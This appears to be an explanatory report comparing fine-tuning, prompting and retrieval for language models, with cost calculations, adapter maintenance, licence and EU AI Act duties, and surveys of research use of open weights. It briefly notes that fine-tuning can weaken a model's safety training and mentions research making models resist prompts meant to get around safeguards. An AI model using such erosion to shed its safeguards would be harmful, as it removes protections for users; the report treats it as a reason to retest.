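A tuned model can also learn the wrong pattern. The anxiety labels came from the forum where each post appeared, and 69.3% of posts from the anxiety forum contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. When Huynh and Pham deleted the names of the conditions from the test posts, the tuned Qwen fell from 0.812 to 0.559, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 0.806 to 0.720. Training on about 10,000 of these posts probably taught Qwen to rely on the word. The two models differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that training caused the larger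 drop. But a screening tool is most useful for people who haven't named their condition, and on their posts the prompted model would be the better choice.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares training a model on examples from artificial languages with putting such examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning did better on new strings that resembled the training examples, but the two methods did equally well on strings that didn't. Someone who tunes a model for a narrow skill should therefore test it on the inputs it will receive, including unusual ones.

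### New facts

Continued pretraining on an article makes that article's wording more probable. The model may still fail to answer a question that words the fact differently or combines it with another fact. Retrieval avoids this problem by putting the article in the prompt with the question.

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with retrieval on events from 2024. It tested three models with about 7 billion weights, all trained before the events, on more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions written from Wikipedia articles, each meant to require more than one fact. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 0.25. The instruction-following version of Llama 2 scored 0.326 unaided, 0.392 after continued pretraining on the articles, and 0.753 with retrieval.

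Supervised fine-tuning scored highest, at 0.884, but under conditions that would rarely hold in practice. One chatbot wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, both from the same short passages, so the training answers probably contained many of the tested facts. The tuned model could also have learned what a correct option written by a chatbot usually looks like. A company that wants to answer questions about this morning's news would first have to write training questions covering every fact.

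The result for continued pretraining may be too low, because Yang and colleagues put adapters on only two of the attention matrices and used a low learning rate. Experiments by Thinking Machines Lab suggest that this combination would limit LoRA's performance. Better settings might narrow the gap with retrieval, but the gap is large.

How the training data presents the facts also matters. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) cites earlier work in which models learned new information better from varied paraphrases than from a single text. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models can draw broader conclusions from information in a prompt than from the same information in training data. Tuned models improved when the model first drew conclusions from the information in a prompt and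 those conclusions were added to the training data, but this method requires preparing more data each time the facts change.

For the clinic, retrieval is the better way to supply an insurer's current drug list. Fine-tuning could still help the model use the list, for example by showing it how doctors record a substitution. In some of the earlier work, retrieval and fine-tuning together did better than either alone.

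### Trial and error on one's own tasks

Reinforcement learning usually takes only a single score from each attempt. The attempt itself often contains much more information, such as an error message or a list of the documents a search missed. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a method that uses this text to improve the prompt and leaves the weights alone. It works in a loop:

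1. The software picks a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only a simple one.
2. The model attempts a few tasks with that prompt, and the software records its reasoning, its answers and any written feedback.
3. A language model reads the record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt scores better on the same tasks, the software tests it on a larger set and adds it to the pool.

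GEPA, software that improves prompts by rewriting them, can next rewrite any prompt that does best on at least one task, even if its average is poor. This preserves a variety of strategies. On four tests, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the software always rewrote the prompt with the best average.

The team compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on Qwen3-8B. Across six tests, the average score was 45.2 with the original prompts, 48.9 after GRPO with a LoRA adapter and 54.9 with GEPA's prompts. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each test, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100. GEPA's largest lead was on HotpotQA, where the model has to search for several documents to answer a question. GEPA scored 62.3 on that test and GRPO scored 43.3. GRPO scored higher only on a set of competition mathematics problems, 38 to 32.

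GEPA also works on closed models, since it needs only their outputs. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts optimized for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average to 62.0. An adapter trained for Qwen3-8B would not have worked on GPT-4.1 mini, so people who expect to switch models have a further reason to start with the prompt.

The comparison doesn't show that prompts beat training in general. GRPO had raised the HotpotQA score by only one point after 24,000 attempts, so it may have needed more. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), a team that included two of GEPA's creators, ran reinforcement learning for much longer in *Learning, Fast and Slow*. They used Qwen3-8B on CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's output, and on HoVer-hard, where it checks claims against several documents.

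| Test | Original prompt | GEPA prompt only | Reinforcement learning only | Both, alternating | Attempts in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tests, average (Agrawal and colleagues) | 45.2 | 54.9 | 48.9 | not tested | 24,000 per test |
| CodeIO (Tiwari and colleagues) | 22.8 | 30.2 | 41.4 | 43.7 | about 280,000 |
| HoVer-hard (Tiwari and colleagues) | 2.6 | 10.1 | 19.7 | 22.9 | up to about 77,000 |

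With this larger budget, training raised scores on both tests by more than twice as much as the GEPA prompt did. Starting reinforcement learning from a GEPA prompt gave no lasting advantage. The model finished at 41.5 on CodeIO and 19.3 on HoVer-hard, about the same as with training alone. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that training eventually learns what the prompt supplied. Writing the prompt after training worked better. In a separate test on HoVer-hard, GEPA raised the trained model's score from 16.4 to 19.3, while alternating between training and GEPA reached 21.2.

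A prompt can still help training get started. The team also tried a puzzle that the untrained model almost never solved, so reinforcement learning had almost no rewards to learn from. Training alone made little progress for about 250 steps. With GEPA, which used written feedback on where each attempt had failed, the model began earning rewards after about 50 steps.

There is some evidence that prompting reaches a limit on other tasks. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), optimizing the prompt with GEPA improved Qwen3-8B's tic-tac-toe play, but the model stayed well below a reference player. The study concludes that further progress would require changing the weights. The tuned prompt also made play much more repetitive, reducing the number of different games against one opponent from 96 out of 200 to 6.

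Supervised fine-tuning did worse than reinforcement learning on the one task where a study compared them closely. If a provider accepts only examples, a clinic can still train on drafts that pass an automatic check. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares this approach with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on a synthetic counting task, using Qwen3-4B with LoRA. GRPO scored 10.9 percentage points higher on the same problems with the same checker. Repeating the cycle of drafting, filtering and training three times recovered only 3.2 of those points.

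Prompt optimization has also matched supervised fine-tuning on a business task. Databricks' *Building State-of-the-Art Enterprise Agents 90x Cheaper with Automated Prompt Optimization* reports a test of GPT-4.1 on extracting information from long company documents. Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's score by 1.9 points, the prompt optimizer GEPA raised it by 2.1, and the two together raised it by 4.8. The combined gain suggests that training and prompting improved different things. Databricks had an interest in the result because it helped develop GEPA and sells it as part of its platform.

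### Lower cost or less delay

A small model does less computation per token than a large one, and fine-tuning it may remove the need for long instructions. *Exstill* (2026) cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times more efficient to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, counting delay, energy use and computation.

Tuning costs money before it saves any. The number of requests needed to recover that money is

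$$\text{requests needed} = \frac{(D + T + E) \times R}{c_p - c_t}$$

where $D$ is the cost of preparing data, $T$ the cost of training and $E$ the cost of testing. $R$ is the number of times the user has to tune the model over the period, including the first. $c_p$ is the cost per request of the cheapest prompted model that does the job well enough, and $c_t$ is the cost per request of the tuned model.

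Suppose the clinic tunes Qwen3-8B on 2,000 corrected notes. Correcting them takes 167 hours of a doctor's time, which costs about $16,700 at an assumed $100 an hour. Ten training runs on Tinker, to try different settings, cost $44. Checking 200 new notes at five minutes each costs about $1,700. The total is a little over $18,400.

Turning a 2,000-token transcript into a 500-token note costs about 0.07 cents with Qwen3-8B at Tinker's November list prices. It costs 0.22 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna at September list prices, including 6,000 tokens of instructions and examples. The table also includes a larger prompted model at 2.2 cents per note, an assumed price ten times Luna's.

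| Prompted model | Price per note | Notes needed if the clinic tunes once | Notes needed if it tunes twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model (assumed price) | 2.2 cents | 870,000 | 1.7 million |
| Large model at half price | 1.1 cents | 1.8 million | 3.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.22 cents | 12 million | 24 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna at half price | 0.11 cents | 45 million | 90 million |

A clinic with ten doctors who each see 20 patients a day would produce about 50,000 notes a year. At that volume, fine-tuning would take about 17 years to pay for itself compared with using the large model, and more than two centuries compared with using Luna. For a company that served 100 such clinics with one shared format, it would take about two months compared with the large model and two and a half years compared with Luna. But if each clinic needed its own examples and tests, it would have to recover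 their cost from its own notes.

Halving the large model's price roughly doubles the number of notes needed for tuning to pay for itself. Halving Luna's price nearly quadruples it, because Luna already costs only about three times as much per note as the tuned model. If Luna's price halved again while the tuned model's stayed the same, tuning would never pay for itself. Prices for small models may also fall, which would reduce this effect. A cheaper model becoming good enough matters more than these price cuts. Once Luna's notes are acceptable, the clinic should compare tuning with Luna, which raises the number of notes needed from 870,000 to 12 million.

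LoRA reduces $T$, and can also reduce $c_t$ by letting many adapters share one base model, but it doesn't reduce $D$ or $E$. Training accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the initial cost in this example, so making it free would hardly change the result. But if doctors had corrected the notes anyway as part of their work, the clinic would already have the data and would need only about 82,000 notes, less than two years' work, to recover its costs against the large model.

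Published savings often leave these costs out. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) puts the cost of its small medical model at 0.72 cents per case, compared with 1.28 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.10 cents for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 10,000 cases a year, the difference, which the paper calls material, comes to between $38 and $56. At that rate, an initial cost like the clinic's would take more than 300 years to recover. Databricks calculates that after 100,000 requests, running a model has cost far more than optimizing it, but the calculation leaves out the cost of data preparation and testing.

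A better prompt can also lower the cost of the alternative to tuning. In mid-2025, Databricks used GEPA to optimize the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the new prompt, the model scored 2.2 points higher than an unoptimized Claude Opus 4.1 and cost about a ninetieth as much to run. A calculation of whether to tune should therefore set $c_p$ to the price of a cheap model with a well-made prompt.

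### Whether better general models make tuning unnecessary

OpenAI said it was closing its fine-tuning service partly because models had become better at following instructions, and some practitioners had already advised customers to fine-tune less. *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that many teams that fine-tune would do better with prompting or agentic workflows, in which a model works through a task in several steps.

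A tuned model's lead can shrink quickly, as it did on the anxiety posts. Huynh and Pham cite a 2025 study of the same collection in which a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 0.74 with a prompt and 0.86 after tuning. A year later, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846 with only a prompt. The two studies may not have used identical test posts, but a general model came close to the tuned model's score without anyone labelling examples for it. The same could happen on relation extraction, where the prompted models in the comparison are already several releases old.

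Progress in general models also makes tuning a riskier investment. A company that tunes a model commits to one base model, while a competitor with a good prompt can move to each new release. As the break-even table shows, falling prices for prompted models can cancel the savings from tuning before the company has recovered its initial costs.

Sacra's *Prompt-first, fine-tune at scale*, which draws on an interview with the head of the fine-tuning company OpenPipe, argues that a stronger base model improves what both prompting and fine-tuning can achieve. On this view, a company fine-tunes a model that is usually right to make it reliably right at a single job. OpenPipe has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the argument matters only where the prompted model still makes too many mistakes.

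The case for tuning is strongest when the training data is private. However good a general model becomes at reasoning, it can't have learned a pattern that appears only in one company's records. Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *VRLLM*, tested this at the payment company Visa. They used a rank-32 adapter to tune a Llama model with 1 billion weights on billions of labelled card transactions, so that it could identify a rare type of transaction that Visa doesn't name. At the false-alarm rate Visa allows, the tuned model found 38.3% of these transactions, while general models from several companies, including GPT-6 Astra, found none.

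The general models performed better than the zero suggests. GPT-6 Astra gave the rare transactions an average score of 0.26 and the others 0.09, so it had detected part of the pattern, but it couldn't rank them precisely enough to meet Visa's limit on false alarms. Newer general models ranked the transactions better than older ones did. None of these models was given labelled examples, and a few good ones might have helped.

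A prompt could hold only a tiny fraction of Visa's data. Dou and colleagues also gave 800,000 labelled transactions to each of four models designed to learn from tables in their input. The best found 6.1% of the cases. None of the four is a language model, so the result is only indirect evidence about prompting, but it suggests that even a very large set of examples in the input may not replace training.

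Visa's existing model, built for this task and trained on the same data, found 37.5%. The private labels therefore mattered much more than the choice of a language model. Averaging the two models' scores raised the figure to 45.9%, because each found cases that the other missed. The tuned Llama also performed better on merchants absent from the training data. It did much worse when the researchers replaced merchants' names with codes or started from random weights. General knowledge and private data were both useful, so a better base model might also improve Visa's tuned model.

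Feedback from a company's own users is private too, but there is less evidence that training on it gives a lasting advantage. The model that Included Health tuned on its clinicians' corrections shortened notes too much. Feedback can also improve a prompt, and GEPA can do this using written comments from people who grade a model's answers. If doctors keep making the same ten corrections, the clinic can add them to its instructions as rules, which a better general model would probably follow more reliably. Visa can't do the same with patterns spread over billions of transactions, because nobody knows how to write those patterns as instructions.

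## Upkeep, side effects and legal duties of a modified model

A company with a good reason to change a model's weights, as Visa had, also has to maintain the changed model. An adapter fits only the base model it was trained on, so switching to a new base model requires more training and testing. Training can also change behavior that nobody meant to change. Anyone who publishes the modified model has to follow the original model's license and, in the European Union, may take on some of a model developer's legal duties.

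### Why an adapter fits only one base model

LoRA adds the product $BA$ to a matrix $W$, so $BA$ and $W$ must have the same dimensions. The feed-forward matrices have one dimension of 14,336 in Llama-3.1-8B and 12,288 in Qwen3-8B. A full adapter therefore cannot be moved from one model to the other.

Even when the sizes match, the numbers inside two models mean different things. Let $x$ be the list of numbers that enters one of the first model's matrices. Imagine a second model that holds the same numbers in a different order, $Px$, where $P$ is a matrix that shuffles a list. If its weights have the matching order, $WP^{\top}$, then

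$$(WP^{\top})(Px) = Wx$$

and both models write exactly the same text. But the first model's adapter, moved to the second, computes $BAPx$ instead of $BAx$. Each row of $A$ now multiplies the wrong numbers, so the correction is little better than noise. Models that developers trained separately differ by far more than a shuffle.

An old adapter may still load without an error and partly work on an updated version of the same base model, because the model's internal features may have stayed similar enough. For a clinic, that could be worse than a complete failure, because the staff might not notice that the notes had become slightly less accurate.

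### Apple's on-device adapters

Apple puts a language model on its phones, tablets and computers, and for version 26 of its operating systems it let app developers train LoRA adapters for that model. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each version of the training toolkit contained one version of the model. Developers had to train a separate adapter for each toolkit version to support customers on different versions of the operating system. Apple released three versions of the toolkit, including two betas that it later removed.

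Each adapter was about 160 MB. Apple advised developers to keep adapters on a server, so each device would download only the one that fitted its model. It suggested 100 to 1,000 training examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. It told developers to try prompting first, because adapters were demanding to train and needed retraining when the operating system changed.

Apple then stopped supporting adapters. The last toolkit does not work with version 27 of Apple's operating systems. In June 2026 a developer whose apps relied on adapters asked about a new toolkit in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*. The reply was "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27" and gave no reason.

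Unlike OpenAI's tuning customers, these developers had the adapter files, the training code and a copy of the base model to train with. Their adapters still stopped working on new systems because Apple chooses which model its devices run, so holding the weights protects users only if they also control the machine that runs them.

An app developer can get that control by putting a whole model inside the app. Cult of Mac reports that Apple has a new framework, Core AI, for deploying custom models this way. A model with 3 billion weights would take up about 1.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, more than nine times the size of one of the old adapters.

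### Moving to a new base model

Someone who changes the base model has to train a new adapter but can reuse much of the other work.

| Part of the work | What happens to it with a new base model |
|---|---|
| Example inputs and corrected outputs | Reusable, perhaps in a new file format, if the job is the same |
| Pairs of preferred and rejected drafts | Partly reusable, since the new model makes different mistakes |
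| Scoring code and test questions | Reusable |
| Rank and learning rate | A starting point for a new search |
| The adapter | Useless; train a new one |
| Test results | Out of date; run every test again |

For reinforcement learning, the new model also has to write all its practice drafts again.

The examples make up most of the cost, and the break-even calculation included that cost each time the clinic tuned a model. If the note format hasn't changed and the clinic has kept its examples, a second round of tuning needs only training and checking, which would cost about $1,750 instead of $18,400.

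The timing of this work depends on who holds the weights. A provider that retires a hosted model sets the deadline, as OpenAI has done for January 2027. A clinic with its own copy of the base model can keep the old version running while it tests the new one, and put off the change if the new notes are worse. To do that, it needs to keep the exact base weights, the adapter, the prompt format and software that can still run them. It will probably still have to retrain eventually, because the software will need security fixes and doctors may start to want a different kind of note.

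### Side effects on other abilities and on behavior

The usual training loss doesn't penalize changes in how the model handles requests unlike the training examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, for example, the MIT researchers' model scored more than nine points lower on earlier skills, and continued pretraining made the Llama 2 note-writing model worse at following instructions. LoRA often reduces this forgetting but doesn't prevent it.

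Behavior on the trained task can also change in ways that an average score does not show. A reviewer who measured only length and overall similarity could easily have missed that Included Health's tuned model left absent symptoms out of its notes.

Fine-tuning a model on even harmless data can weaken the safety training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The developer's published safety test results for the original model may therefore not hold for a tuned version.

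Providers and users respond by retesting models after tuning. OpenAI runs automated safety tests on the models its customers tune. Apple told developers to check every adapter for safety as well as quality, and to use the same set of tests for each new version of the model. People who tune an open-weight model on their own machines have to run their own tests. They can compare how the original and tuned models answer the same prompts, including prompts for the new task, prompts for anything else they use the model for, and requests it should refuse. If they haven't merged the adapter into the model, they can also switch it off for requests outside its task.

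Small tests can miss rare failures. If a model makes a serious error in a share $p$ of its notes, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen notes contain none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate when a test finds no errors:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the clinic checks 200 notes and finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.5% of notes contain one. At 50,000 notes a year, that allows for about 750 notes with serious errors. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require checking 3,000 notes and finding no serious errors, which would take a doctor 250 hours at five minutes each. Automatic checks can cover more notes, but they find only errors someone has anticipated. Doctors who review every note before signing it provide a further safeguard.

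People who download a model that someone else has tuned may learn little about how it was made or tested. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including their model cards, the pages on which publishers describe their models. A derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording suggests that software generated them. A short card gives the next user little to rely on, even if the publisher did test the model.

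### Licences for modified models

An open-weight model's licence determines what someone may do with a modified version. Permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, make up more than 60% of the licences that publishers report on Hugging Face, but many well-known models have come with stricter terms.

| Licence | Main duties when publishing a modified model | Main limits on use |
|---|---|---|
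| MIT | Include the copyright notice and the licence text | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files | None |
| Llama 3.1 Community License | Include the licence, display "Built with Llama" and start the new model's name with "Llama" | Meta's list of prohibited uses; the largest companies need separate permission |
| Gemma terms | Give every recipient a copy of the terms and pass on the limits on use | Google's list of prohibited uses, which includes generating pornography |
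| Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0 | Credit the author and note any changes | No commercial use |

Most of the duties in the middle column begin when someone distributes the model. A clinic that tunes a Llama model for its own doctors has little to publish, but it must still follow the limits on use. A licence can define derivatives broadly, so it may cover an adapter even though the adapter contains none of the original weights.

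Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 links between a parent model and a derivative, and found that the derivative's publisher stated a different licence from the parent's in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. The changes mostly ran in one direction. The researchers ranked the 20 most common licences to fit the changes as closely as possible, and 84% of changes went from a higher-ranked licence to a lower-ranked one. If changes had been equally common in both directions, only about half would have gone down any ranking.

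Restrictive licences were mostly near the top of this ranking, and Gemma's was first. Models under the Gemma terms most often led to derivatives labelled Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't include Google's limits on use. Some derivatives of non-commercial models carried licences that allow commercial use. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement.

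The 15% figure counts changes of licence, not violations. Some licences allow a publisher to release a modified version under other terms, and a company can change the licence on its own models. The study also relied on the labels that publishers chose, which may be wrong. But relabelling a Gemma derivative as Apache 2.0 doesn't remove Google's conditions. A company that plans to use a derivative commercially should trace it back to the original model and read that model's licence as well.

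### The one-third rule in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. A provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider.

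The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat those who modify a model as providers only if they significantly change its generality, its capabilities or the large-scale risks it poses. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

Few people who fine-tune come anywhere near that line. Full training takes about three multiply-adds, or six arithmetic operations, per weight per token. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, that comes to

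$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. One third of this is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. The table shows how far below the line various amounts of full fine-tuning would fall.

| Further training of the 8-billion-weight model | Operations | Distance below the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens, as in the clinic's job | $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ | 500,000 times |
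| 100 million tokens | $4.8 \times 10^{18}$ | 50,000 times |
| 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining | $9.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 250 times |
| 5 trillion tokens | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ | At the line |

LoRA uses about a third less computation than full fine-tuning, so it falls further below the threshold. At Tinker's November price for Qwen3-8B, even training an adapter on 5 trillion tokens would cost about $2.2 million.

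The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, so a fixed threshold would have been easier to cross with a large model than with a small one. If modifiers don't know how much computation the original model's training took and can't estimate it, they use a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for a model that the law classes as posing systemic risk. Even the lower figure is about 7,000 times what full fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would use in this example.

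Modifiers who cross the threshold must document only their own changes and the data they used. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on the full duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. With a hosted service, it may be unclear whether the customer or the company running the service made the modification. The Commission decides case by case and notes that control over the weights may be an important factor. A customer who tunes a closed model without ever holding its weights can therefore argue that the provider is responsible.

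The one-third rule appears to be unchanged since July 2025. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, but a law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), lists no change to the rule. The European Commission's help pages for companies repeat the rule and add that few modifications may reach the threshold at present, though more could as people use more computation to modify models. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers becoming providers as exceptional. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

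Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

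A company that stays below the one-third line may still have duties because of how it uses the model. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and education. The July amendments postponed these rules until December 2, 2027, and until August 2, 2028 for AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. In Mayer Brown's example, software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk if its scores are the main basis for the decision. That classification depends on the software's purpose, so an employer can't avoid it by prompting a closed model instead of fine-tuning.

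## Researchers, and the uses that require the weights themselves

Unlike the clinic, which only needs good notes, many researchers want to know how a model produces its output. They may be studying where a model stores a fact, or how coarsely they can round its weights before it fails, and they can't learn either from a service that returns only text. Other researchers mainly need to train a model, and hosted services can now do much of that for them.

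### The Georgetown study

Miller and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported in October 2025 on how researchers use open-weight models. They searched for papers that named one of eight model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, in the title or abstract. For each family they reviewed the 100 most cited papers, or every paper with at least two citations if there were fewer than 100. This gave 557 papers from 2019 to 2024, including some duplicates.

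The team then removed papers that only mentioned a model or only prompted it, since neither requires the weights. In the remaining papers, they counted a use only if they could support it with a quotation. Second and third readers reviewed the unclear cases. That left 258 papers that needed the weights, covering seven kinds of use.

| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | A team at Ohio State University trained open models on chemistry problems, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks |
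| Examining a model's internals | 27% | Researchers worked out how the feed-forward layers build up a prediction |
| Compression | 27% | Nvidia researchers cut a Mistral model from 12 billion weights to 8 billion, and a Llama model from 8 billion to 4 billion |
| Modification | 16% | A team in Singapore edited the layers most important for safety, so that the models better resisted prompts designed to get around their safety training |
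| Continued pretraining | 8% | Researchers trained Llama 2 on a large collection of medical articles and guidelines |
| Combining models | 8% | Researchers blended the weights of a general model and a biology model |
| Hardware benchmarking | 1% | Researchers ran a compressed version of Llama 3 that also reads images on a MacBook Pro and a Xiaomi phone |

Many papers count towards more than one row. Of the 174 that fine-tuned a model, 149 trained it on new data, usually labelled examples.

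The team had removed papers that only prompted a model, so the 67% that involved fine-tuning is a share of papers that needed the weights, not of all research with open-weight models.

Universities and other educational organizations contributed to 87% of the papers and companies to 50%, and the two worked together on about 35%. American organizations contributed to about 65% of the papers and Chinese ones to 38%, with 12% involving both countries. Academics can rarely afford to pretrain a model, so they benefit a lot from open weights. They also publish more than companies do, which Miller and colleagues think probably explains most of the academic share.

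For comparison, the team reviewed 195 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3. Researchers had used one of these closed models in 129 of them, always by prompting, which is the eighth use in the study. None tuned either model, but the team knew that OpenAI sold fine-tuning, so they looked further and found eight papers that had tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. These came from the papers already under review and a separate keyword search, and brought the closed-model total to 137.

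Some researchers who tuned closed models described what they couldn't do with them. One team trained GPT-3.5 to plan a car's path, using records of human driving. They couldn't measure how long the model itself took to respond, so they didn't know whether it was fast enough for a real car.

### Limits of the sample

The absence of tuned GPT-4 and Claude 3 models is weak evidence about what researchers wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists Claude 3 Haiku as tunable through Amazon's cloud. But OpenAI opened GPT-4o for tuning only in 2024, and papers take time to collect citations, so highly cited papers from 2024 or earlier would not include most work done with these services.

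The label "needs weights" also depended on what OpenAI offered at the time. Miller and colleagues assessed whether a researcher could have done each paper's fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. The service didn't offer direct preference optimization when they read the papers, so they counted papers that used it as needing weights. OpenAI later added the method. During the project it also halved the amount of training data a customer could upload, from 1 GB to 512 MB. Some papers didn't report how much data they had used, so the team couldn't tell whether it would have been within the limit.

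Under the study's test, every kind of fine-tuning will count as requiring the weights once OpenAI's self-service tuning closes in January, even though other companies' services can do far more than OpenAI's could.

The choice of papers and models adds further bias. The search missed papers that used a model without naming it in the title or abstract, and all research that companies kept private. The selection of models favored American ones that were popular on Hugging Face and did well on benchmarks. None of the eight families came with its training data, so the study can't show what researchers do when they have both the weights and the data. For example, researchers who want to trace a model's bias back to the text that caused it would need a model such as OLMo, whose developers released both.

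### Which models researchers use now

Larger surveys of the literature describe each paper in less detail. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, examined about 522,000 papers that cite a foundation model, meaning a large pretrained model that people can adapt to many tasks. They used a language model to classify the sentences around each citation, and corrected for its errors. They estimate that 60,500 papers published in 2023 used a foundation model unchanged and 20,700 customized one by fine-tuning or a similar method.

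Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted have been open. Scientists customized the model in 40% of open-model adoptions and 18% of closed-model adoptions. This gap probably reflects scientists' choices as well as their access to the weights, since someone who plans to change a model has good reason to pick an open one.

Most of these models differ from those in the Georgetown study. Vision models account for 62% of use and language models for 25%. In 2024, nearly three quarters of the models that scientists adopted had fewer than a billion weights. By the usual rule of thumb, fully fine-tuning a model of that size takes less than 16 GB of memory, not counting activations. Many scientists can therefore change every weight on a single graphics card, and have little need for LoRA or a hosted service.

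A more recent study, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), covers only language models. It identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used one in their research. Among papers that used only one model family, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Open-weight families reached 44.0%, and half of that was Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Llama had 8.6%, down from 12.0% a year earlier.

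Two thirds of the Georgetown papers came from searches for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and only 7% from searches for Qwen. The study is therefore a poor guide to which models researchers use today, and the mix of uses may also have changed.

Growing use of open-weight models doesn't prove that more researchers need the weights. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that papers with authors at Chinese institutions had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% for papers with no link to China. For other open-weight models, the chances were 15.0% and 18.5% respectively. If openness were the attraction, researchers in China should also have used those other models, such as Llama, more often. Price, performance, language and ease of access could all explain the pattern, and the data can't separate them. Dunivin also counts training, tuning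 and testing a model as use, so the figures don't show how many researchers changed the weights.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) gives a rough breakdown of papers about foundation models themselves. In its sample, 36.1% dealt with adapting or analyzing models after pretraining, 48.7% with running them and 13.3% with pretraining.

### What a training service can take over

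Tinker or a similar service, with custom loss functions and downloadable adapters, would have met some of the needs that Miller and colleagues counted, but far from all.

| Use | Can the service do it? |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, with LoRA and any loss based on token probabilities |
| Continued pretraining | Partly, because LoRA learns less from very large datasets |
| Examining internals | Only the token probabilities and the finished adapter |
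| Compression | No, apart from some ways of training a small model to copy a large one |
| Combining models | No |
| Modification | Only changes that ordinary training can make |
| Hardware benchmarking | No |

**Fine-tuning.** Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains that a customer's loss function receives the training data and the model's log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to each token. Fireworks AI runs a service that works with Tinker's software and describes the full exchange. Its processors run the model and send back the log-probability $\ell_t$ of each token. The researcher's computer calculates the loss $L$ and how much it would change if each $\ell_t$ changed. It returns those numbers, and the service uses them to find the gradient for the trainable weights $\theta$:

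$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_t}\,\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial \theta}$$

The researcher supplies the first factor and the service supplies the second, so any loss that depends only on the log-probabilities will work. SimPO, a training method from the University of Virginia and Princeton, was one of the Georgetown study's examples of research that closed models ruled out. It resembles direct preference optimization but doesn't need a frozen copy of the model, so its loss depends only on log-probabilities from the model being trained. A researcher could now test it without holding the weights.

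A loss that involves anything else inside the network, such as a penalty on the activity of a particular neuron, would not work this way. The service also limits which weights training can change. Thinking Machines offers only LoRA, so researchers can't use it to study new kinds of adapter, such as the 13-weight updates of Morris and colleagues.

**Continued pretraining** uses the ordinary loss on plain text, so Tinker can run it. Training an adapter for Qwen3-8B on 20 billion tokens would cost about $8,800 at November prices. Fireworks AI also offers to train all the weights, on processors reserved for one customer, which would avoid LoRA's weakness on datasets of that size. A researcher who wants to publish the model should first check that the company will let them export it.

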